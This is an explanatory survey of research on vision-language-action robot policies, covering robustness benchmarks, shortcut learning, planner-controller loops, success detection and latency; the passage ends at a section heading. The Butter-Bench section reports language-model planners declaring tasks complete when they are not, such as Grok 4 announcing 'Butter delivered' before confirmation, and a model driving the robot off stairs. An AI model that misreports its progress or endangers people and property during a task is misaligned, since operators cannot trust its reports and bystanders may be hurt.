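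Guo and colleagues address this by training the policy on many disturbances at once. They search for the small action errors that the policy handles worst and train on those. They also alter the images and instructions in ways that shouldn't change the right action, and train the policy to keep its action the same. Average success over the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. Success under action disturbances also rose, but at 53% it was still the lowest of any group.

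They also tried the method on a real arm, with disturbances such as a neon light, garbled speech and miscalibrated motors. Without disturbances, every policy picked up a blue bowl in every trial, so those trials did not show how much the policies differed under disturbance. With disturbances, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time after 25 demonstrations and 65% after 100, while the new method reached 92.5% and 95%.

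### Scenes from another dataset

LIBERO policies are trained and tested in the same simulator. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes policies trained on real robots and tests them in simulated copies of real scenes. Its software takes a video of a robot at work, estimates the camera's position, builds three-dimensional models of the objects, fills in the background behind them and tunes the simulated arm to move like the real one.

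Researchers built a hundred scenes from three collections of robot recordings, Bridge, DROID and RH20T, and tested six vision-language-action models in them. A vision-language model estimated how far each run had progressed. For the Bridge scenes, people also made 8,749 comparisons between pairs of videos, which ranked the six models in the same order as the vision-language model's estimates.

The policies did much worse in the DROID and RH20T scenes than in those from Bridge, a common source of training data for such models. New backgrounds and rearranged objects also lowered their scores in the Bridge scenes. Jangir and colleagues conclude that the models are specialized to their training environments.

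The results fit that conclusion, but unfamiliarity may not be the only cause. SpatialVLA was the only one of the six models with RH20T in its pretraining data, yet RoboVLM did far better than the others in the RH20T scenes, with 19.05%. X-VLA, one of the two best models in the Bridge scenes, scored zero in the RH20T scenes. Harder tasks or poorer reconstructions could explain some of the fall, and the experiment can't separate their effects from a lack of transfer.

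### Why a policy may ignore the instruction

A policy can take a shortcut from image to action, repeating the movement that usually goes with a scene whatever the instruction. *APT* (2026) explains why training allows this. Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction, and let H measure uncertainty, so that H(a | v) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the image is known. Then

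0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The middle part measures how much the instruction helps predict the action. It can't exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. In the dirty-table example, the image determines the instruction, so that uncertainty is zero and the policy can ignore the words without doing worse in training. *APT* argues that training then tends to find the simpler policy, which uses only the image.

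*LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of runs across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them.

To reveal the shortcut, researchers can keep the scene the same and remove the instruction, or replace it with another that the robot could carry out there. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, did both. These are their results without an instruction:

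| Policy | LIBERO, with instructions | LIBERO, without | Goal tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The ten Goal tasks all use the same scene, so the image doesn't show which task to do. A policy that always did the same task would score 10%. In the other groups, the scene is enough to identify the task, and two of the policies could often succeed without an instruction.

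π0's lower score doesn't mean that it listens well, since an empty instruction may simply confuse it. When Fang and colleagues gave it new but possible instructions in familiar scenes, it completed the requested task in 9.6% of runs and the old one in 45.0%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

In one group of tasks, the researchers removed the object used in the old task and kept the new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so although some requested tasks may have been too hard for the policies, difficulty can't explain every failure.

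They also tried to make the instruction count for more. Their method computes one action with it, a₁, and one without it, a₀, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀), with ω above 1

The best version raised π0.5's success rate on requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered its completion rate on the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. So in many runs, the robot stopped doing the old task but still failed at the requested one.

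Words can also trigger a memorised movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 followed instructions about top and bottom 100% of the time in tests, but instructions about red and blue only 5% of the time. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the arm still moved down when the red object was on top. Making such a policy respond more strongly to words could make it perform worse. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) makes the same point about instructions that trigger a familiar path after the target has moved.

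### Training against the shortcut

In September 2026, Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, proposed latent interface training. It has two stages:

1. The part of the model that produces movement trains without images. It receives the instruction, the robot's joint state and the pose that the hand should have at the end of the action chunk, and learns to produce the chunk.
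2. The images return, but they can affect movement only through 100 learned tokens. Training also requires these tokens to encode the end pose from the first stage.

The second stage minimises the error in the actions plus 0.3 times the error in reconstructing the pose. This is meant to make the tokens keep information about where the hand must go and drop details such as the lighting. In operation, the robot needs only the usual images, instruction and joint readings.

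Across four models, the method raised average success on LIBERO-Plus by 3.87 to 10.70 points without lowering average success on LIBERO. π0.5 gained the most, rising from 68.97% to 79.67%. An experiment with another of the models, MolmoAct2, supports the proposed mechanism. Restoring its movement network's direct access to the images lowered its LIBERO-Plus score from 71.92% to 67.74% but left its LIBERO score almost unchanged.

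Those scores can't show whether a policy follows instructions, because LIBERO-Plus never changes the task. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing the goal but not the scene. The ordinary policy kept heading for the old goal, while the newly trained policy turned towards the new goal. But they illustrated this with individual trajectories, so there is no success rate to compare with those of Fang and colleagues.

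The two versions of each model also started with untrained movement networks, which makes the comparison fair, but both score lower than a fully pretrained policy. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites a LIBERO-Plus average of 85.7% for π0.5, compared with 79.67% with the new method. It is unknown whether the method would improve the fully pretrained version.

The real-robot results are less convincing when broken down by task. With new lighting, successes over three tasks rose from 16 to 21 out of 30. One task, moving an egg from a pan to a bowl, rose from 3 to 9 out of 10, while the other two together fell from 13 to 12 out of 20. With a changed camera set-up, and with extra objects, a single task again gained more than the total, so the other tasks together did worse.

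### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of five VLAs on nine tasks, with 11,800 runs in three simulators and 1,115 on a real arm. For each kind of change, the researchers compared how simulated and real tests ranked the policies, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

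They also measured how costly the mistakes in ranking were. *PolaRiS* (2025) explains this measure, called mean maximum rank violation, as the average worst gap in real performance between policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order. Lower is better:

| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Average cost of misranking |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |

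With only five policies, a random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Averaging over three or four kinds of change helps a little, but each kind is tested on the same five policies. Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised the benchmark's correlation to 0.875, though the researchers warn that too much fine-tuning can hide how well a policy generalises.

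In the study's tests on the real arm, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by new layouts, while blur and lighting did the least. REALM reproduced that pattern, but in VLA-Arena new layouts appeared far more harmful than unfamiliar objects. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena could spend months working on new layouts when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem.

A simulator's choice of scenes can also make policies look better than they are. Jangir and colleagues found that every policy they compared scored much higher on SIMPLER's four scenes than on their own 70, although both sets were based on the Bridge recordings. However, they have little evidence that their own scenes predict real performance. They recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and tried three policies. Two succeeded in both simulation and reality, and one failed in both.

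LIBERO and its variants weren't built to match a particular real robot, so RageVLA's 59% success rate on swapped objects isn't an estimate of how often a real arm would succeed. Such scores are more useful for finding a weakness, such as ignoring the instruction, than for predicting a failure rate.

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* finds that many real-world tests use only 10 to 20 runs per task, and that just 16.7% of papers report confidence intervals or anything similar. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a range wider than many of the improvements that developers report.

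## How do failures pass between a planner and the controller it commands?

Most tests in the last section gave a VLA one instruction and checked the result. Clearing a table takes a series of instructions, and in many recent systems a planner issues them one at a time. The planner receives new images between steps, so it can detect a failed grasp and tell the VLA to try again. But it can also issue a command that the VLA handles badly, or move to the next step even though the VLA has not done the current one.

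### The two-level loop

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study by a different team from the one behind RaC, describe most such systems with one loop. If the job is to put all the cubes into the green cup, it runs like this:

1. The planner receives the camera images, often with some text about the scene and a record of earlier steps.
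2. It issues one command, such as "put the red cube into the green cup".
3. The VLA acts on that command, using new images as it goes, until a stopping rule fires.
4. The planner receives the new scene and issues another command.

In symbols, the chance that the whole system takes action a is

π(a | o₁ … oₜ, G) = Σ π_VLA(a | oₜ, ℓ) · π_planner(ℓ | mem(φ(o₁) … φ(oₜ)), G)

summed over the possible commands ℓ. G is the user's overall instruction and oₜ is the observation at moment t. The function φ prepares each observation for the planner, for example by turning an image into text, and mem selects how much of the past the planner receives. The stopping rule determines how long each command stays in force.

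In the formula, the VLA receives the latest command but not G, so if the planner names the wrong cup, the VLA can't correct it. The planner doesn't receive the VLA's actions, so it has to work out what happened from the prepared observations, the memory and any verdict that comes with the stopping rule.

Hu and colleagues tested this loop on a simulated pair of arms at a table, with 200 runs of each of 15 tasks and a limit of two minutes per run. Short tasks took one placement, and long tasks took two or three. Reasoning tasks described the objects indirectly, as in "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". The last column comes from a real robot that had to put fruit on plates of the same colour:

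| System | Short | Long | Reasoning | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 fruits |
| VLA with a basic planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| VLA with the best planner set-up | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The basic planner received raw images, kept no memory, did no reasoning before it answered, and took over again at fixed intervals. The best set-up changed all four. In simulation, it also received information a real robot wouldn't have, such as exactly which objects were touching. The real robot had only its cameras, so its result is the better guide to practice, but it covers just five trials of three fruits each. With so few trials, the difference between 9 and 12 could easily be chance, though the difference between 3 and 12 probably isn't.

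### Commands that the VLA can follow

A planner needs a steerable controller, meaning one that follows commands even when the wording or the target changes. Hu and colleagues compared three VLAs under the same planner. Two of them, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, were trained only on data from real robots. The third was the smaller model after fine-tuning on demonstrations from the simulator used in the tests.

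That fine-tuning ought to have helped, since it gave the VLA practice in the right environment. Instead, it produced the worst system of the three. The last column is a rough prediction of long-task success, made by multiplying the short-task rate by itself once for each extra placement (four of the five long tasks need two placements and one needs three):

| VLA under the planner | Short | Long | Reasoning | Long, predicted |
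|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% | 55% |
| 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% | 37% |
| 1 billion, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 27% |

The first two VLAs fail at long tasks about as often as they would at a chain of short ones. The fine-tuned VLA does far worse on long tasks than its results on short ones predict, so something else must go wrong when the planner gives it a series of commands. Hu and colleagues think fine-tuning made the VLA less able to follow slightly reworded commands, and a planner words each command in its own way. The results fit that explanation, although some long tasks also used cubes and cups that the short tasks did not.

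A second experiment, with different models, had a similar result. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction and put it under a planner on tasks adapted from LIBERO. Success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. Training on a single instruction is extreme, but a company that fine-tunes a VLA for its own site and tests it only with the instructions from training could also miss the damage until a planner starts rephrasing them.

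For the planner, reasoning before answering mattered more than size. It raised the scores of the smallest planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 48.7% to 58.2% on long tasks and from 58.5% to 75.2% on reasoning tasks. These scores matched or beat those of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 53.1% and 74.4%. The benefit varied considerably, as the mid-sized model, Flash, gained about five points on long tasks and almost nothing on reasoning tasks. In the LIBERO experiment, increasing planner size eightfold also brought no steady gain.

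However, these jobs are easy to plan, because anyone who understands the sentence knows that the banana and the pen both go in the bowl. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger planners may matter more for tasks like using an unfamiliar coffee machine.

### What the planner learns about the scene

A planner that receives only images can miss what happened in the last step. The standard system succeeded on 38.8% of long tasks with raw images. When Hu and colleagues had a model first describe each image in words, long-task success was no better, at 35.7%, and success on reasoning tasks fell from 69.2% to 62.8%. One possible reason is that the planner relies on the descriptions even when they contain errors.

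Descriptions worked better when the model first drew bounding boxes, which are rectangles marking where each object is in the image. Text built from these boxes raised success to 47.9% on long tasks and from 67.6% to 73.9% on short tasks, but made no clear difference on reasoning tasks. Because the boxes come from the same image, they add no new information, so the gain suggests the planner was failing to use some of what the image already contained.

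The best results, 52.4% on long tasks, came from adding the simulator's record of which objects were in contact. The planner can use that record to distinguish a gripper holding the banana from one hovering over it. On a real robot, touch sensors might supply some of the same information.

Success was about the same whether the planner received only the last step of the current run or the whole run, and summaries of the run often lowered it slightly. Notes from earlier runs did help. After ten practice runs of the same task, a model wrote a few lines about which commands the VLA could carry out, and success on long tasks rose from 52.4% to 60.0%. The planner benefited from learning what the VLA could do, but it seldom learned this from failures within a single run.

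### When is a step finished?

The simplest way to decide when the planner takes over again is to use a timer. Hu and colleagues recommend giving the VLA four to eight seconds per command. At eight seconds, a two-minute run allows 15 commands. Much longer intervals leave the robot working on steps it has already finished or cannot complete until time runs out, while shorter ones require more calls to the planner.

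On long tasks, the success rate was 43.5% when the planner estimated how long each command would take, compared with 52.4% with the timer. The estimates fail because a VLA's timing is unpredictable. The same grasp may work on the first try or take three.

A success detector did best overall. In this study, it was a VLM that judged whether the robot had completed the command, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain". It raised success from 72.6% to 80.9% on reasoning tasks and from 52.4% to 57.4% on long ones. The gain on long tasks is less certain because the paper gives two different figures for the same standard set-up, 52.4% and 58.2%. The detector also had unusually good evidence because it received contact data from the simulator, so its instructions could define "picked up" as touching the gripper and not the table.

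To test how a less accurate detector would affect the system, the researchers corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of its outputs. At 10%, the system did as well as before or slightly better. At 30% and 50%, false reports of success reduced performance sharply, while false reports of failure reduced it moderately.

If the detector wrongly reports a failure, the robot keeps working on a finished step and loses some time. If it wrongly reports success, the planner starts the next step with the cube still on the table, and later commands may depend on that cube being in the cup. A timer doesn't create this problem because it returns control without reporting success.

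Real detectors will probably do worse than the corrupted ones. In the experiment, each error was independent of the last, so a wrong "no" was likely to become a right "yes" at the next check. Hu and colleagues point out that a real detector may make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, if the robot's forearm hides the cup from the camera at one check, it may still be in the way at the next.

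### Twenty steps in a row

Checking each step matters more in longer jobs. If a job has 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Now suppose a detector catches 90% of failures, and the robot may retry each step once. A step goes well if the first attempt works, or if it fails, the detector catches the failure and the second attempt works:

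0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.99275

A job of twenty such steps succeeds about 86% of the time. Removing the limit on retries raises that only to about 90%, because the job fails if the detector misses even one failed step.

The calculation is generous to retries in several ways, and fairly modest changes undo most of the gain:

| Assumption about each step | 20 steps all succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% success, no retry | 36% |
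| One retry, detector catches 90% of failures | 86% |
| The same, but one failure in five cannot be undone | 73% |
| The same, but the detector catches only half of failures | 59% |
| The same, but half of failures happen again on every attempt | 56% |
| One retry with all three problems | 44% |

Some failures can't be undone, such as a cup rolling off the table or milk missing the glass. The detector row covers false reports of success, which Hu and colleagues found very damaging. In the row below it, half the failures have a lasting cause, so retrying doesn't fix them. When all three problems are present, the detector and the retry together add only eight points.

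When the cause of a failure persists, a planner can help by changing something before the next attempt. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra directs a Unitree G1 humanoid through five skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer. After a missed grasp, the robot tries a different grip or standing position. If that doesn't work, it reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan. The researchers have shown this on two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, with no success rates, so the example doesn't show how often the approach works.

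Test results show the same gap between steps and whole jobs, though they don't follow the simple formula. The Vietnamese article *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark released on November 28, 2026, with 16 jobs in settings such as cafés and warehouses. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate tasks when each began from a prepared state, but only 5 of the 16 whole jobs. Those jobs were also run with free-floating grippers, so the limits of a robot's body didn't apply. None of the nine models that had to control a complete simulated robot finished a job.

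The totals of 80 tasks and 16 jobs suggest five steps per job. If each step had an independent 57.5% chance of success, a robot would finish about one of the 16 jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five. Retries may explain some of the difference. Failures probably also cluster in hard jobs, so steps in the easier jobs succeed more often. The average success rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how many whole jobs a robot will finish.

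### A coding agent that uses a VLA as a tool

In the loop described so far, the VLA makes every movement. *Harness VLA*, the system by Zhang and colleagues that did well on LIBERO-Pro's rearranged tasks, gives the VLA a much smaller role. Its planner is a coding agent, a language model set up to write commands, run them and read the results. It can call six simple motion programs, such as moving the hand to a point or opening the gripper, and a seventh tool that runs the VLA in short bursts. The VLA is frozen, meaning its weights never change.

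The agent uses the VLA mainly for grasping, tight placements, and operating objects such as buttons and drawers. To pick up a milk carton, it might move the hand near the carton with a motion program, call the VLA to grasp it, check whether the carton rises with the hand, and then carry it to the basket with another program. In the LIBERO tests, only about 16% of the agent's calls went to the VLA.

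This arrangement limits how far a failure can spread. In one run, the agent called the VLA to grasp a box of cream cheese and set off towards the basket. On the way it found the hand empty, so it went back and tried again. A VLA working alone might have opened an empty hand over the basket. The agent can also place the hand where the scene resembles the VLA's training data, so the next attempt differs from the failed one.

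Zhang and colleagues report gains of 38.6 points on LIBERO-Pro and 27.1 points on RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark. On LIBERO-Pro, their system scored 82.4%, against 43.8% for an earlier agent called RATS, whose reported results cover only six of the eight groups of tests and leave out the longest tasks. On RoboCasa365, their system scored about 57%, against 30.0% for RLDX-1, the VLA it used there, although they also list another system with a published score of 35.3%.

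A comparison with the same VLA working alone shows more directly what the planner added. Zhang and colleagues tried three language models as the planner:

| Test | VLA alone | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro, swapped objects and new targets | 50.0% | 72.1% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
| RoboCasa365, single skills | 60.0% | 92.2% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
| RoboCasa365, familiar combinations | 21.3% | 61.3% | 47.5% | 43.8% |
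| RoboCasa365, new combinations | 5.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 42.5% |

The last row complicates Hu and colleagues' conclusion that planner size matters little. With the same VLA and tools, GPT-6 Astra succeeded roughly three times as often as the other planners on new combinations. It did worse than GPT-5.5 on familiar ones, possibly because it ran at a low reasoning setting. A stronger planner seems to help most when the job is hard to plan, which was rarely true in the cube and fruit tasks.

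Reasoning before acting also helped in a separate set of LIBERO-Pro runs, where a Codex agent succeeded 78.5% of the time with high reasoning and 62.5% with none. On Goal tasks with changed instructions, it succeeded 77% of the time with high reasoning and 15% with none.

### Conditions behind the Harness VLA results

The agent had several advantages that the VLA alone did not. Before the scored runs, it practised each task from one starting arrangement, where it could reset the scene and retry until it succeeded. It then stored the successful sequence of calls so that it could fill in new positions later. On LIBERO-Pro, this practice seems to have used the changed version of each task, which was new to the VLA. The scored runs used new starting arrangements and allowed no resets.

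Practice turned out to be very important. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Goal tests without it, using Claude Opus 4.7:

| Goal tasks | VLA alone | Agent without practice | Agent with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New target or action | 45% | 79% | 87% |
| Objects swap places | 42% | 31% | 87% |

Without practice, the agent could still work out what a new instruction meant. But when objects had moved, the VLA did better alone than under an unpractised planner. The agent apparently needed to know where to put the hand before calling the VLA, as well as which object to move.

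The agent also received depth images, which let it convert a point in a picture into a position in space, and it could read the benchmark's signal that the task was complete. That signal removes the most damaging error in the detector experiment at the end of the task, but the agent still had to judge whether each grasp had worked. On the real robots, a person reset the scene and confirmed success. Zhang and colleagues present those runs as demonstrations and give no success rates for them.

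They also tested how much the agent's live decisions mattered. Their Flash Mode turns a successful run into a fixed procedure and fills in new object positions each time. The procedure allows up to three grasp attempts and skips the carrying step if it can't confirm a grasp. Without a planner, it succeeded in 72.6% of runs. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best procedure for each task using the same starting arrangements they scored it on. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from splitting the task sensibly and checking each grasp, which a fixed program can do once an agent has worked out the procedure.

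### When a planner does harm

A planner can also make a good controller perform worse. In *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models supervise a VLA that controlled a simulated arm. The combined system did worse than the VLA alone. It lost most of the VLA's performance with older models and came close to matching it with the best newer ones. The strongest models did improve results on tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself.

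The better supervisors were better at recognising when the VLA's proposed action would fail. They didn't accept every proposal, which would have added no protection. A supervisor can also create failures by overruling good actions.

These results are fairly consistent with those of Hu and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. In their tests, a basic planner added nothing on short tasks, which the VLA could already attempt from a single command. *Harness VLA* gained less than a percentage point on the standard LIBERO tasks, where the VLA alone succeeded 95.3% of the time. A planner mostly adds another possible source of failure when the VLA already does the job well, but it is useful when the job is longer than the VLA can manage or the instruction needs interpretation.

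Most language models can't yet control a robot well enough to replace the VLA. When Berman and colleagues had language models move the arm directly, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, is much better at this, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found the same division of strengths in Astra's results. On the RoboDojo benchmark, Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models were good at precise movements but struggled with tasks that needed general knowledge.

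### Passing the butter

To study the planner alone, researchers can give it a robot so simple that almost nothing can go wrong in the controller. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small wheeled robot that already had software for mapping, driving and avoiding obstacles. A language model chose actions such as driving to a point, taking a photo or sending a message. The job was to deliver butter in an office. Each model attempted five partial tasks and one complete delivery, with five runs of each.

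The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. Three people controlling the robot through the same tools averaged 95%, although they didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand. The models are from 2025, and current ones may do much better, but the failures are useful because a VLA caused none of them.

Many of the failures occurred because the planner wrongly treated a step as complete. In one task, the robot had to wait until the recipient confirmed taking the butter. The models did this in 10% of runs, compared with 67% for people. Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and started back to the charger six seconds later, before anyone could have replied. The driving software had brought the robot to the right place, but the planner treated arrival as delivery.

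In another task, the recipient had left the spot marked on the map. The robot was supposed to notice that the recipient was missing and ask where they had gone. No model did this in any run, while the human operators always did.

The planner could also lose track of its own movements. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly picked out the bag that probably held the butter. To get a closer look, it turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, then made two 90-degree turns to the left. By then the bags were far out of view, and the model gave up and sent the robot back to the charger. The planner had enough information to calculate which way the robot was facing from those three turns, but failed to use it.

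Other failures came from commands that the robot's body couldn't carry out safely. During development, models sent the wheeled robot down stairs. They began to avoid stairs once Sharrock and colleagues told them that the robot had wheels, but they often couldn't tell stairs from a ramp in the camera image. In one case, a model trying to warn people about some stairs moved the robot closer to photograph the stairs and drove it over the edge.

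Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, the only model trained on robot data, scored 27%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results don't show that such training prevents these mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because Google didn't disclose which Gemini model ER 1.5 was built on, and ER 1.5's speed suggests that it was the smaller Flash.

### Better planners, better controllers or better tools?

Improving the VLA doesn't by itself remove these problems, because even a controller that executes commands perfectly needs the right command in a form it can use. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing the VLA with a scripted program that carried out almost any command perfectly, provided that it could recognise the verb and the objects. Success on a group of hard long tasks was about 95% with the best planner set-up and close to zero with the basic one. The script did nothing when it couldn't recognise a command,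 which is stricter than a real VLA, so the gap is probably exaggerated.

Better planners don't remove the need for good control either. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. The models had no VLA to do the grasping, and whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms.

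Sometimes the quickest way to improve performance is to change the connection between the planner and the controller. Laurente-Ticong also reports an experiment by Robocurve, a non-profit that tests robots, in which GPT-6 Astra controlled real arms and had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then added tools for adjusting the arms' speed and for sending several commands without waiting for the model to respond after each one. With these tools, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts under the same limit on calls.

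## What do delay and imperfect hardware add?

A correct command from GPT-6 Astra can arrive too late if the robot or the object is moving, though a bottle lying on a table usually stays put while the model computes. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and acts on each camera image 200 milliseconds after the camera took it. The arm travels 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 metres in that time. If the image shows the hand at a handle, a command to close the hand closes it 10 centimetres past the handle.

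Moving the arm at a fifth of the speed reduces the error to 2 centimetres, but it doesn't help if a person is moving the object.

### Where the time goes

The delay begins in the camera, which takes time to capture and send an image. Published figures often leave this time out. For example, *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines delay to include the model and the network but not the camera.

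The model usually takes longer. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on a Jetson AGX Thor, an Nvidia computer that a robot can carry. Computing one chunk took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained little of this range. VLA-0 is only slightly larger than GR00T N1.7 but took 53 times as long, because it generates its actions as 208 tokens, one at a time.

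Better software can remove much of the delay. The researchers cut π0.5's time from 318 to 44 milliseconds by compiling the model, replacing the program that runs it and storing its weights in 4 bits. In that time, the arm in the example would move 2 centimetres instead of 16. However, only two of the 18 models had software with all these improvements.

A robot can also send its images to a faster computer elsewhere. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists estimated delays for π0. The last column adds how far an arm moves in that time at 0.5 metres per second:

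| Where the model runs | Estimated delay | Arm moves |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | 52.6 ms | 2.6 cm |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0.4 cm |
| Nearby server, 4G | 73.0 ms | 3.7 cm |
| Distant data centre, 4G | 273.4 ms | 13.7 cm |

These estimates are calculated from what the hardware could achieve, so real delays are probably longer. Before optimisation, π0.5 took about six times as long on a Jetson Thor as the table's estimate for π0.

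The ranking is more reliable than the exact times. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) concludes that a server is faster than the robot's own computer unless the network is very slow or the data centre is far away. Running the model on the robot also drains its battery, which shortens its working time by up to about 45%, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). The main advantage of on-robot computing is that the robot still gets new actions when the connection is poor or fails.

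### How a chunk delays the robot's reaction

Even a fast model can't make the robot react to a sudden event while it is still carrying out an old chunk. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculate how long that reaction takes. Let C be the time to compute a chunk and E the time to carry it out, and suppose the robot stands still while it computes.

If the event happens just before the robot takes an image, the reaction comes after C. If it happens just after, the robot has to finish the current computation, carry out that chunk and compute another, which takes 2C + E. An event is equally likely at any point in between, so the average is the midpoint:

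average reaction time = 1.5C + 0.5E

The G1 humanoid in CLIFT replans every 1.6 seconds (E). If computing a chunk of actions takes 0.1 seconds, the robot takes 0.95 seconds on average to react, and 1.8 seconds at worst. Replanning every 0.4 seconds would cut the average to 0.35 seconds.

Chen and colleagues describe an example of poor reactivity on this robot. With π0.5 as the VLA, the hand lost its grip on a bottle, the bottle tipped over, and the robot still went through the motion of inserting it into a cup carrier. The long chunks can't fully explain this, because Google's On-Device model also used 1.6-second chunks and more often detected a failed grasp and retried. The researchers attribute the difference to broader pretraining. They didn't vary the chunk length, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the 1.6-second chunks reduced reactivity.

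Slow reactions also didn't prevent high success rates. CLIFT fine-tunes the VLA on labelled practice runs, much as RECAP does. After two rounds, the On-Device model's success rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle, and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate between its hands. Each figure comes from 100 runs, but the tests reused the five to ten object layouts from practice. The objects also stayed where they were unless the robot moved them, so the robot had few unexpected changes to react to.

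### Computing the next chunk while the current one runs

In asynchronous execution, a robot computes its next chunk while it carries out the current one, so it doesn't have to stand still. By Lu and colleagues' formula, this reduces the average reaction time to C + 0.5E. For the G1 in the example, that saves only 0.05 seconds, so continuous motion is the greater benefit.

The robot moves while the model computes. With a 200-millisecond delay and 50 commands a second, the first ten actions of a new chunk are already out of date when it arrives. The simplest method is to start with the eleventh. The arm may then jerk, because the new chunk may not continue the motion already under way. The remaining actions are also still based on an image taken before the delay.

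Agouzoul compared this method with four remedies on 40 LIBERO tasks, using a small VLA called SmolVLA. The longest delay was 20 steps, or one second of simulated time. These are approximate success rates:

| Method | No delay | 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the outdated actions | 61% | 10–12% |
| Make the new chunk continue the motion under way | 75% | 20% |
| Train the policy to continue the motion itself | 57–60% | 25–33% |
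| Give the policy the state expected at execution | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| Correct every action using the newest image | 70% | 58% |

LIBERO's objects don't move by themselves, so nearly all of the drop in performance comes from the robot's own movement. The humanoid in CLIFT avoids this problem by finishing each action chunk before it replans.

The fourth method uses the commands already set for the delay to predict where the hand will be when the next chunk starts. In the opening example, those commands will move the hand 10 centimetres, so the software adds 10 centimetres to the measured position before the policy computes the next chunk. But the LIBERO test supplied the true future position, which a real robot doesn't have, so the result in the table is an upper limit.

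Correcting the robot's position does not update the old image, so *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts the image as well. Neither prediction can include a surprise, such as a person taking the can away.

To handle surprises, the robot has to use a newer image before it acts. *PACT-VLA* (2026) generates several chunks during the delay and uses the latest image to choose among them. On three real-robot tasks, π0.5's average success rate was 82% with this method, compared with 60% when it only skipped outdated actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) goes further, using a small, fast policy to edit the large model's chunks to fit the newest observation.

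### When the world does not wait

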